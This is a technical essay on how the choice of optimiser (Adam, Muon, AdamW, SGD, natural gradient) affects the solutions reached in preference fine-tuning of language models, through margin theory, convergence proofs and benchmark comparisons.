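Each optimiser's norm depends on the form of its updates. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount in a step, so the sum of its step sizes limits how large any weight can get, and sign descent raises margins as much as it can within that limit. Spectral descent does the same, but with a limit on the largest singular value of a weight matrix.

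Gradient descent settles on a direction very slowly. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound on the error in that direction, but it cuts the bound on the loss a thousandfold. So a loss curve that looks flat near zero is poor evidence that the model's behaviour has stopped changing.

The bound for Adam also contains the number of features as a factor, which makes it uninformative for a network with billions of weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin results to networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c. It also covers mixtures of optimisers, treating a run that uses Muon for the weight matrices and a sign-based rule for the other weights as one optimiser whose norm is the larger of the two rules' norms.

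### When the gradient becomes very small

Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. While gradients are much larger than the constant, Adam behaves like sign descent. Once they are much smaller, it divides every weight's gradient by nearly the same number, so its steps become proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

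Fan and colleagues observed both phases on synthetic data with five classes of points. With constants between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, Adam first approached the largest max-norm margin. After about 10,000 steps, that margin began to fall and the L2 margin began to rise. This change came earlier with larger constants. They consider the first phase the relevant one in practice because training rarely lasts long enough for all gradients to fall below the usual constant of 10⁻⁸. A rough calculation supports this view. If a model with 7 billion weights has a gradient with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly across the weights, each weight's gradient is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the usual constant.

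Muon has a similar second phase. The practical version avoids a slow exact calculation by dividing the gradient matrix by its overall size plus 10⁻⁷, then applying a fixed polynomial five times to bring the strengths of the matrix's separate directions close to 1. When the gradient is far smaller than 10⁻⁷, the polynomial acts almost linearly, so the update is nearly a multiple of the gradient.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that practical Muon converges to the L2 max-margin direction, as gradient descent does. The differences between its steps and those of gradient descent add up to a finite total, which doesn't affect the weights' final direction because the weights grow without limit. For the version without momentum, however, the proof needs a very small step size. At the default settings, with features of size 1, the step size can be at most about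 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below practical learning rates.

Before this phase, practical Muon need not maximise either margin. If we put the length and formality weights on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix, the training pair becomes diag(2, 1), a case that Wu and colleagues also use. Gradient descent moves along diag(2, 1) and spectral descent along diag(1, 1). Five applications of Muon's standard polynomial give diag(0.69, 1.11), so the formality weight grows faster than the length weight, even though the responses differed more in length. For updates of this size, Muon favours the more formal response in the new pair by a wider margin than spectral descent does.

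Wu and colleagues show that slowly increasing the number of polynomial steps during training can restore the spectral result, if the polynomial and constant are chosen suitably. So two teams that both report using Muon could reach different solutions in the long run because of a setting that neither considers important.

### DPO as a maximum-margin problem

The margins of a real language model are not linear in its weights, so Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, approximate the model near its starting weights. For each pair, they compute how the margin responds to a small change in each weight and treat this list of slopes as a fixed feature difference. DPO then becomes logistic regression on a very long list of features.

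Their lemma also assumes that the pairs are separable in these features and that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, the change in weights tends towards the direction with the largest L2 margin. In this limit, only the support pairs, those with the smallest margins, determine the update. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may fail during training of large models.

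Researchers tested whether real training concentrates on a few pairs by adding up how strongly each of 1,000 pairs pulled on the weights over a run. If all pairs pulled equally, the top tenth would account for 10% of the total. In two sizes of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, the top tenth's share was about 11% after one epoch (one pass through the data), 29–32% after 100 epochs and 40–44% after 1,000. In two models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the share rose much faster, from 11–12% after the first epoch to 44–52% after the third.

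These measurements fit the maximum-margin account, but they don't show which norm applies. Solutions with the largest max-norm or spectral margin can also depend on a few difficult pairs. A mislabelled pair that the model never learns to rank would also keep influencing training, even though it would violate the lemma's assumption of separability. Sasaki and Sato don't name their optimiser, so the runs can't show whether AdamW and gradient descent select the same pairs or the same direction.

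They also found that more than 90% of the entries in a typical DPO feature difference are close to zero, because the two responses share many words, whose effects cancel. Gradient descent barely changes the corresponding weights. In its first phase, Adam moves a weight with a small but steady gradient about as far as one with a large gradient. If some gradients are below Adam's stability constant and others are above it, different weights could be in different phases at the same time.

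### Runs of one to three epochs

Developers usually train on a preference dataset for one to three epochs, so the limit of infinite training may be a poor guide to the model they get. Suppose there are ten pairs. In nine, the preferred response is 2 units longer and equally formal. In the tenth, it is 1 unit more formal and equally long. The L2 max-margin direction is (0.5, 1), which puts twice as much weight on formality as on length.

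Early in training, every pair contributes about equally to the gradient, so the nine pairs about length dominate. With β = 1, a step size of 1 and one gradient step per epoch, three epochs of gradient descent change the length weight by about 1.32 and the formality weight by about 0.15. Formality takes roughly 400 epochs to overtake length. If one response were 1 unit longer and the other 1 unit more formal, a three-epoch run and a thousand-epoch run with the same optimiser would therefore favour different responses.

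The 11% share after one epoch suggests that short runs are in this early regime, where the average pair has more influence than the hardest pairs. The larger models' results suggest that some runs leave it by the second or third epoch. Stopping early limits how far the weights move, and therefore how confident the policy becomes, but the optimiser still affects the direction they move in. In the ten-pair example, sign descent moves along (1, 1) from its first step, while gradient descent starts along (1.8, 0.1).

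### Finite targets and penalties

IPO sets a finite target margin of 1/(2β), so the weights no longer need to grow without limit, and β affects the result again. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and for the single training pair (2, 1), every weight change (*a*, *b*) with 2*a* + *b* = 5 has zero loss. Gradient descent ends at (2, 1), while sign descent with shrinking steps ends at (1.67, 1.67). Their margins on the new pair are 0.5 and −0.83, so the two optimisers still prefer opposite responses, as they did under DPO.

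The targets amount to one linear equation per pair, so when weights outnumber pairs, there are generally many solutions. Gradient descent started from zero change reaches the solution that changes the weights least, as measured by the L2 norm. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises the same objection to IPO and describes a shortage of constraints as "almost always the case". Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' uniqueness proof avoids the problem by assuming full support and a separate logit for every response.

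IPO also constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities can fall, with the lost probability going to responses outside the dataset. Sasaki and Sato recorded such a fall under DPO in a GPT-2 run on 100 pairs. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones. The gap between the two averages grew, but the comparisons did not determine which other responses became more likely.

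The L2 penalty from the previous section, (λ/2)‖Δ‖², makes the solution unique when the loss is convex. For the single pair under DPO, with β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the only minimum is at about (1.13, 0.56). Sign descent may start along (1, 1), but if it converges to the minimum, it ends at the same point as gradient descent and favours the longer response. The penalty favours gradient descent's answer because it measures size with the same norm, L2. A penalty based on another norm could favour sign descent's answer instead.

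### What AdamW's weight decay does

AdamW also includes a penalty of sorts, called weight decay, but it works differently. With step size *s*, averaged gradient *m*, typical squared gradient *v*, stability constant ε and decay strength λ, each weight follows

$$w \;\leftarrow\; (1 - s\lambda)\,w \;-\; s\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The shrinkage is outside the fraction, so Adam's rescaling does not affect it. If the weights settle, the shrinkage and the fraction must balance. The fraction then has a size of at most 1, so no weight can end up larger in size than 1/λ.

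Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, analyse training on the full dataset with ε = 0. They prove that if AdamW converges on a convex loss, it reaches the lowest loss possible with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The theorem requires step sizes that never increase but sum to infinity, and *m* must not average over a longer period than *v*. For non-convex losses, the end point is guaranteed to satisfy only the first-order conditions for such a minimum. They prove a parallel result for normalised steepest descent in any norm, so spectral descent with weight decay minimises the loss within a limit on the spectral norm.

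For the single DPO pair with λ = 0.01 and weights that start at zero, the theorem gives weights of (100, 100). This solution is finite and unique, but it lies in sign descent's direction, so a model trained with AdamW favours the more formal response, while one trained with an L2 penalty favours the longer one. Weight decay also leaves ties under IPO, where every solution of 2*a* + *b* = 5 within the limits is still a minimum.

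The stability constant can reverse the result. At (100, 100) the gradient is around *e*^(−300), so with the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ the fraction is almost zero and cannot balance the decay. The terms balance instead at about (8.5, 4.4), which is close to gradient descent's direction, and the longer response ranks higher again. A theorem that is correct for AdamW without the constant can therefore predict the wrong ranking for AdamW as developers run it, if they train until the weights settle.

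A preference fine-tuning run stops long before then. With λ = 0.01, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 steps, weight decay shrinks the weights by about 0.01% in total. *On the $O(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{K^{1/4}})$ Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by $\ell_1$ Norm* (2025) reports that networks trained with λ = 0.01 stay inside the limits in practice, so the limits have little influence. In a short run on the single pair, AdamW moves along (1, 1). Its decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas an L2 penalty on Δ pulls them towards the reference policy. Developers who want the L2 penalty's unique solution have to add that penalty to the loss.

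## What changes when the problem is not convex?

In the previous section's examples, the loss was convex, but optimisers reached different answers because the data did not determine the solution in some directions. Language models add the difficulty that their objective is not convex in the weights, so a point with zero gradient need not be optimal. The update rule can therefore affect whether training finds the best policy, settles on a worse one or stops before it converges. Theorists can still prove that some rules reach the best policy when the policy is tabular, meaning that it has a separate logit for every response, but they can prove much less for neural networks.

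### The same objective in logits

The penalised objective is strictly concave in the response probabilities but not in the logits, which are what training changes. Take two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and let *z* be the first logit minus the second. The average reward is then σ(*z*), the S-shaped logistic curve, which bends upwards when *z* is negative, as a concave function never does. Adding a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy gives the curve a single peak, but it still levels off on both sides. A concave function can't level off once it has started to fall. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that the fine-tuning objective is non-concave even for a tabular policy.

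With the penalty in place, this does little harm to a tabular policy. The slope of the objective *J* in the logit of response *y* is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(y)} = \pi(y)\Big[\, r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - J(\pi) \Big]$$

At finite logits, every π(*y*) is positive, so the slopes are all zero only if the bracket is zero for every response. Only the closed-form optimum π\* satisfies this condition.

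Without the penalty, the bracket is the response's reward minus the average reward. The slopes then also approach zero whenever one response, good or bad, takes nearly all the probability. Giving one response all the probability would require infinitely large logits, so training never reaches that point, but it can become extremely slow nearby.

### Guarantees for tabular policies

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses policy gradient without a penalty. It assumes exact gradients, which average over all possible responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the average reward converges to its maximum. After *t* steps, the gap to that maximum is at most a constant divided by *t*, and no step size up to 1 improves on the 1/*t* rate in the long run.

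The constant can be very large. For responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, Mei and colleagues compare two starting policies. From (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), training gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it first moves towards the second response and needs more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. In problems with many successive decisions, policy gradient can take exponential time or longer just to bring the shortfall down to a fixed level, according to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023).

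Natural gradient avoids this delay when its updates are exact. It adds η*r*(*y*) to each logit, where η is now the step size. For softmax policies, this is the same as mirror descent with a KL divergence. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that its shortfall shrinks exponentially. From the unlucky start above, with the same step size of 0.4, the best response reaches a probability of 99% after about 155 steps. If both runs stopped at 1,000 steps, the two models would favour different responses, although both rules eventually lead to the same policy.

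With an entropy bonus, policy gradient also converges exponentially fast, as the 2020 paper shows. The same holds for the KL penalty, because penalising the divergence from π_ref is the same as adding β log π_ref(*y*) to each reward and an entropy bonus of strength β. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves exponential convergence for any constant step size below a threshold. So for one prompt, a fixed reward model and exact gradients, the penalised problem has one solution, and policy gradient and natural gradient both reach it.

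The 2020 proof guarantees only that each step removes a share of the error proportional to the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response. In the GPT-2 run from the previous section, the average log-probability of a preferred response was −247 after one epoch. With a share proportional to *e*^(−247), the guaranteed progress is negligible over any feasible number of steps.

### Two endpoints with the same reward

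In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Without the penalty, natural gradient starting from the reference policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) adds the same amount to the logits of A and B. Their odds therefore stay at three to one while C's probability shrinks towards zero, and the policy converges to (0.75, 0.25, 0).

Policy gradient instead moves a logit faster when its response is already more probable. In the limit of very small steps, the logits of A and B follow

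$$\frac{d\theta(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\pi(C), \qquad y = A \text{ or } B$$

because the reward of 1 exceeds the average reward by exactly π(C). Since π(*y*) is proportional to *e*^(θ(*y*)), the quantities *e*^(−θ(A)) and *e*^(−θ(B)) fall at the same speed, and the difference between them never changes. If each logit starts at the logarithm of its probability, that difference is 1/0.6 − 1/0.2, or about −3.33. As A's logit grows without limit, *e*^(−θ(A)) approaches zero, so *e*^(−θ(B)) approaches 3.33 and B's logit stops rising. All the probability ends up on A.

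| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Natural gradient, when average reward reaches 0.99 | 0.743 | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| Policy gradient, when average reward reaches 0.99 | 0.903 | 0.087 | 0.010 |
| Natural gradient, end | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either rule with a penalty of β = 0.5, end | 0.725 | 0.242 | 0.033 |

Both unpenalised runs reach the maximum reward. If A is a cautious reply and B a blunt one, policy gradient eliminates the blunt reply because the reference policy happened to give it less often, even though the reward model scores the two equally. *Small steps no more* (2025) points out that exact policy gradient keeps a mixture of tied responses only from a set of starting points with zero measure, so a run from a randomly chosen start would keep just one of them with probability one.

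Natural gradient ends at the same point that the penalised optimum approaches as β shrinks to zero. After *t* exact steps, natural gradient has multiplied each reference probability by exp(η*t* × reward) and rescaled, which gives exactly the penalised optimum for β = 1/(η*t*). Stopping an unpenalised natural gradient run early is therefore equivalent to choosing a penalty strength. Policy gradient has no such equivalence here, because it changes the odds of A over B from the first step.

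### When the update uses sampled responses

A language model has too many possible responses for exact updates, so in practice it samples a few, and the update uses only their rewards. The sampled version of natural gradient divides each reward by the response's probability to keep the estimate correct on average, so sampling *y* raises its logit by η*r*(*y*)/π(*y*).

Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.9, both start at 50%, and η is 1. If the first sample is B, its logit rises by 1.8 and its probability rises to 86%. A second B raises it to 95% and a third to 98%. Multiplying these probabilities over an endless run gives about a 39% chance that every sample is B. The chance that every sample is A is only slightly higher, about 41%. Two runs with the same rule, rewards and starting policy can therefore end with opposite answers.

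Mei and colleagues (2021) prove the general result that, when rewards are positive, any response, however poor, has some chance of ending up with all the probability under sampled natural gradient. Policy gradient avoids this because sampling *y* raises its logit by only η(1 − π(*y*))*r*(*y*), which shrinks as *y* becomes dominant. Even if B came up every time, the probability left for A would fall no faster than 1/*t*. The sum of 1/*t* over all steps is infinite, so A is certain to come up again. Under natural gradient, the probability left for A would fall exponentially and its sum would be finite, so A may never come up again.

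This leads to a trade-off between certainty and speed. Mei and colleagues show that if a rule commits to some inferior response as fast as to the best one, it cannot both reach the best response with certainty and have any chance of converging faster than 1/*t*. The theorem assumes that sampling the best response every time raises its probability at least as much as any other sequence of samples would. It also assumes noiseless rewards, which human feedback never provides.

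*Small steps no more* allows for noisy rewards and proves that sampled policy gradient converges to the best response with probability 1 as the number of steps goes to infinity. This holds at any constant step size, provided no two responses have the same average reward. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the total reward lost over a finite run, but his bound needs a step size no larger than about the square of the smallest reward gap divided by the largest, a requirement he calls "disappointing". If the smallest gap is 0.01 and the largest is 1, the step size must be roughly 0.0001 or less.

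The KL penalty does little to prevent premature commitment in the two-response example. Suppose β is 0.1 and we subtract a penalty of β log(π/π_ref) from each sampled response's reward. Even as B's probability approaches 1, its penalty never exceeds 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. Each further sample of B still raises its logit by at least 0.83, and the chance of seeing only B remains about 39%. The sampled rule can therefore miss the penalised problem's optimum, even though that optimum is unique.

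A baseline, a number subtracted from every reward before the update, matters far more. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, so theorists had mostly treated it as a way to reduce noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that it can determine where training ends. In one test, two options had rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so every sampled option gained probability. Of 100 runs, 5% settled on the option with reward 0 at the smallest of three step sizes, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

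Another experiment, with three options and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimises noise. These two baselines produce the same amount of noise. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option. With the lower baseline and the noise-minimising one, some runs with each got stuck on the second best. The average reward of the current policy worked well as a baseline, although convergence could be slow.

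GRPO and similar methods subtract an average of this kind, so the 39% failure rate greatly overstates the danger in practice. When there are only two responses, subtracting the average makes every update go in the right direction. When there are more, a mediocre response still gains probability whenever it scores above the average of the policy's current responses.

Mei and colleagues suggest that commitment explains why reinforcement learning results vary so much between random seeds, since people often interpret PPO as a form of natural gradient. But PPO also limits how far each update can change the policy, and Mei and colleagues don't settle what effect such limits have.

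### Flat regions and limited time

Training stops after a fixed budget, so a slow approach can matter as much as a wrong destination. Razin and colleagues prove a limit on how fast policy gradient can raise any reward, and the limit holds for any model that produces text token by token through a softmax, including neural networks. It depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the policy would give. For the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount, training needs a time of at least order

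$$\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts, at the start}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the hidden factors include β, the maximum response length and how strongly the weights affect the logits. When the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the gradient is small. The harder part of the proof shows that higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

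Ranking accuracy doesn't prevent this. A reward model that scores two equally likely responses 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them the same way as one that scores them 1 and 0, but its reward variance is 2,500 times smaller. For a tabular policy, policy gradient without a penalty would take 50 times as long to make the same change. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising true reward than one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly. The effect was milder in their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, where training on a learned reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward because the learned one separated responses more widely.

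Variance is also low when the policy gives nearly all its probability to one response. Natural gradient works much better than policy gradient in that case. In the table, the better of two responses has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Both rules run with exact gradients and very small steps for 10 units of training time. The percentages show the probability of the better response.

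| Reference policy | Reward variance at start | Natural gradient | Policy gradient | Shared optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 85% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99.8% | 92% | above 99.9% |

On the first prompt, the two policies behave in almost opposite ways, although they converge towards the same optimum. Policy gradient takes about seven times as long as natural gradient to reach 85%. A larger step size would speed it up, but no single step size would make it match natural gradient on both prompts, because the delay depends on where the policy starts on each prompt.

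The theorem covers policy gradient with exact gradients and very small steps. Adam rescales small gradients, so a landscape that is flat in every direction should slow it less, at least until sampling noise exceeds the gradient. Two teams using the same reward model could therefore make very different progress for reasons unrelated to the optimum.

### Neural networks and the choice of minimum

In a neural network, changing one weight alters the probabilities of many responses at once, so the tabular proofs don't apply. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends them to log-linear policies, but only under conditions on the features. In general, the remaining guarantee is that the gradient becomes small at some step. With *K* again the limit on how fast the gradient changes, each step of size 1/*K* still lowers the loss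 by at least ‖∇*L*‖²/2*K*. The total decrease cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, so the smallest squared gradient norm over *T* steps is at most 2*K* times that gap divided by *T*. Training therefore comes close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

A stationary point can be a poor solution. An example is the earlier log-linear policy whose only feature is length, with rewards of 1, 0 and 1 for short, medium and long answers. Training starts at the reference policy, where the gradient is zero because the pulls towards short and long answers cancel exactly. At β = 0.2, a small move in either direction would raise the penalised objective, but a run with exact gradients never leaves the starting point. If the gradients are estimated from sampled responses, the first few samples can determine whether the run ends with short or long answers.

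When a network has many minima, different optimisers may also tend towards different kinds. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that they do, and that researchers should choose optimisers for the solutions they produce as well as for speed. For their main evidence, they compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They used each optimiser to train small networks, starting from the same weights, on three versions of the MNIST handwritten digit images in sequence, with the pixels rearranged in each version. Averaged over ten seeds, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest final accuracy across the three tasks, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions.

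In another test, a network was trained on two digits at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it also kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference.

Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a method. Both tests also measure performance on data that was no longer in the training set. The final task only loosely constrains how the network handles earlier digits, so the difference could come from that freedom, as in the previous section, as much as from separate minima. The tests are therefore relevant to repeated fine-tuning, where new comparisons may replace old ones, but they are weaker evidence about a fixed objective.

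Pascanu and colleagues' other main example is a rule that scales each weight's update by a power of the weight's size. Small weights then hardly move, so training favours sparse solutions, in which most weights stay near zero. The evidence comes from earlier work that obtained sparse networks by rewriting the weights in a different form. Pascanu and colleagues concede that changing the model's form might achieve whatever changing the optimiser can, but they point out that developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model can still choose the optimiser when the architecture is fixed.

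In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) provide independent evidence from four small network designs, again on MNIST. They compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss to choose its direction. For each design and optimiser, they trained from 75 random starts and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. When they stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two methods did about equally well, but the quasi-Newton solutions were further apart and the paths between them passed through higher loss. With longer training, the quasi-Newton method also found deeper minima that SGD never reached, and the models at those minima did worse on new images.

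This comparison varied both the optimiser and the batch size, since SGD used batches of 64 images and the quasi-Newton method used the full dataset. The distance between two networks' weights is also an imperfect measure of how differently they behave, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

Neither study fine-tuned a language model, and fine-tuning may limit such differences. Pascanu and colleagues cite work that divides training into a short early stage, when a network jumps between regions of low loss, and a longer stage, when it stays in one roughly convex region. A pretrained language model may already be in the second stage. They also cite a finding that researchers could interpolate between the weights of models fine-tuned for different rewards without losing average performance, which suggests that those models stayed in the same region.

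### Updates that change the objective

So far each rule has pursued the same objective as its rival. Some changes that look purely numerical alter the objective itself. Suppose one loss, *L*₊, falls as preferred responses become more likely, and another, *L*₋, falls as rejected responses become less likely. Developers can add the two gradients and take one step, which is called gradient accumulation, or take a step on each loss in turn. In the second case, the second gradient comes from weights that the first step has already moved. If the order is random, two steps of size *s* are on average equivalent, apart from smaller terms, to one step on

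$$L_+ + L_- - \frac{s}{2}\,\nabla L_+ \cdot \nabla L_-$$

The extra term favours weights at which the two gradients point the same way. Its influence vanishes as the step size shrinks. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF* (Shigida and Yu, 2025) derives a version for many batches. It also reports a preliminary test on Llama 3 8B, using correct and deliberately faulty solutions to maths problems. Training with accumulated gradients soon diverged, while training with alternating steps did not. However, the alternating run used half the learning rate instead of the intended 71%, so smaller steps alone might explain its stability. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the test used AdamW.

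A second proposal changes the objective on purpose. Under ordinary policy gradient, the best response keeps earning more than the average reward, so its logit rises without limit. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* suggests comparing each response's reward with a learned prediction for that response. Once the prediction is accurate, updates for that response stop. In the post's simplest setting, where the predictions start at zero, each logit's total change equals the response's reward.

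The final policy is then proportional to π_ref(*y*)*e*^(*r*(*y*)), which is the KL-penalised optimum for β = 1, although the rule contains no penalty. In the three-response example, this policy would be (0.687, 0.229, 0.084), which differs from both unpenalised endpoints. One commenter preferred an explicit KL or entropy term because it makes the optimal policy easier to work out.

The prediction did not clearly hold in a network. Michael Einhorn trained a three-layer transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal, against its own previous move. With PPO, the network immediately learned the best strategy, alternating between the two moves. With the new rule, results were inconsistent over ten trials. The network usually began by alternating and then drifted slowly, perhaps towards the predicted policy but more likely, according to the post, towards choosing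 both moves equally often.

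## What happens in experiments when only the optimiser is changed?

When researchers change only the optimiser used to fine-tune a language model, the resulting models often get similar benchmark scores, even if their weights have changed in very different ways. These experiments use tasks with checkable answers or supervised data, so they are only indirect evidence about preference fine-tuning.

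### SGD against AdamW

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the human labellers and the reward model. It marks each response, for example by comparing its final answer with a known solution. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared four optimisers in this setting, namely SGD, AdamW and two that lie between them. SGD with momentum follows a running average of past gradients but doesn't rescale each weight's update. RMSProp rescales the updates but follows only the current gradient.

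They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights) on 35,000 maths problems, using GRPO with a penalty strength of 0.001 for about 270 steps per run. They tested each model on five sets of maths problems and one of science questions, with responses limited to 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), as in training, or to 8,000. The table gives mean scores over the six tests.

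| Model and response limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

For Qwen3-8B at 8,000 tokens, SGD and AdamW score half a point apart, but AdamW changed far more of the weights. AdamW left 91.30% of the weights within 0.00001 of their starting values, and SGD left 99.99%. In a model with 8 billion weights, that means AdamW changed roughly 700 million and SGD roughly 800,000.

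The pattern also held under PPO, where SGD left 99.92% of Qwen3-8B's weights unchanged and AdamW left 87.9% unchanged, with similar scores. In a longer run of 500 steps, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on puzzles that became harder as it improved. SGD left 99.8% of the weights unchanged, compared with 86.7% for AdamW. Its final score was 0.6 points lower than AdamW's at 8,000 tokens and 1.5 points lower at 16,000.

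### How much of the difference is noise?

Two of the six tests are past papers of AIME, an American maths competition, with 30 questions each. One AIME question changes the score on its own test by 3.3 points and the six-test mean by 0.56 points, which is about the gap between SGD and AdamW for Qwen3-8B at 8,000 tokens. Treating every answer as an independent draw gives each mean a standard error of about 2.3 points.

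RMSProp has the highest mean for that model because it got 25 questions right on the 2024 paper, while SGD and AdamW each got 19. Without that paper, its mean would be the lowest of the four.

SGD with momentum did worse than plain SGD for Qwen3-8B and Llama, but better for Qwen3-1.7B. Its largest shortfall, 8.7 points for Qwen3-8B with a 3,000-token limit, comes entirely from AIME, where the model trained with momentum answered 13 of the 60 questions correctly and the one trained with plain SGD answered 30. That difference is too large to be explained by a few unlucky questions. With an 8,000-token limit, however, the momentum model answered 34 correctly and the plain SGD model 38. Momentum may have made the model write longer solutions, which the lower limit cut off before the answer but the higher limit mostly did not. If so, momentum affected the way the model writes more than its ability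 to solve the problems.

Scores also vary between training runs, but Mukherjee and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a very similar recipe and three seeds. With AdamW, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.8 on OlympiadBench. These are the two largest maths tests, so scores on smaller ones such as AIME probably vary more. Most of the differences in the table could therefore be due to chance. The results are good evidence that SGD can train these models about as well as AdamW, but weak evidence that either one is better.

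The difference was larger on coding. With Qwen3-1.7B, the share of problems solved in a single attempt was an average of 8.7 points higher with SGD than with AdamW. When each model had ten attempts, the gap was only 1.6 points. The two models could solve nearly the same number of problems, but the SGD model was more likely to write a correct program on any one attempt.

Unequal tuning may have contributed to this result. Mukherjee and colleagues tried five learning rates for SGD in a maths run, from 0.001 to 10, but kept AdamW's at 10⁻⁶ throughout. A higher rate might have taken AdamW further in the same number of steps.

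### Why SGD might keep up

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that momentum and rescaling contribute less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. At step 50 of training Qwen3-1.7B, they measured the cosine similarity between AdamW's running average of past gradients and the current gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They think the running average goes out of date because every update changes the policy, which changes the responses used to compute the next gradient.

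Noise could produce the same similarity score, so the score isn't enough to decide between the two explanations. A gradient estimated from a small batch of right-or-wrong marks may be mostly noise, and would then be nearly at right angles to the average even if the objective hadn't changed. In that case, averaging over more steps should help.

To assess rescaling, the paper compares how much the typical gradient size varies between weights in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning. The standard deviation was about 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning. But AdamW's rescaling depends on the ratios between gradient sizes, and shrinking all gradients by the same factor would lower the standard deviation without changing those ratios. By the paper's estimate, AdamW's effective step size during reinforcement learning ranged from about 0.1 to 100 across weights. AdamW was therefore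 still treating weights very differently, although this seems to have made little difference to the scores.

SGD's learning rate of 0.1 is at the bottom of that range, so for the same gradient, SGD moved most weights 10 to 100 times less than AdamW did. The 99.99% figure is partly a result of that learning rate. SGD also reached a comparable reward at a learning rate of 1, which would presumably have pushed more weights past the threshold for counting as changed.

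### Rounding hides small changes

Part of the sparsity (the large share of weights that appear unchanged) comes from limited numerical precision. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores only two to three significant digits, so rounding tends to erase any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size.

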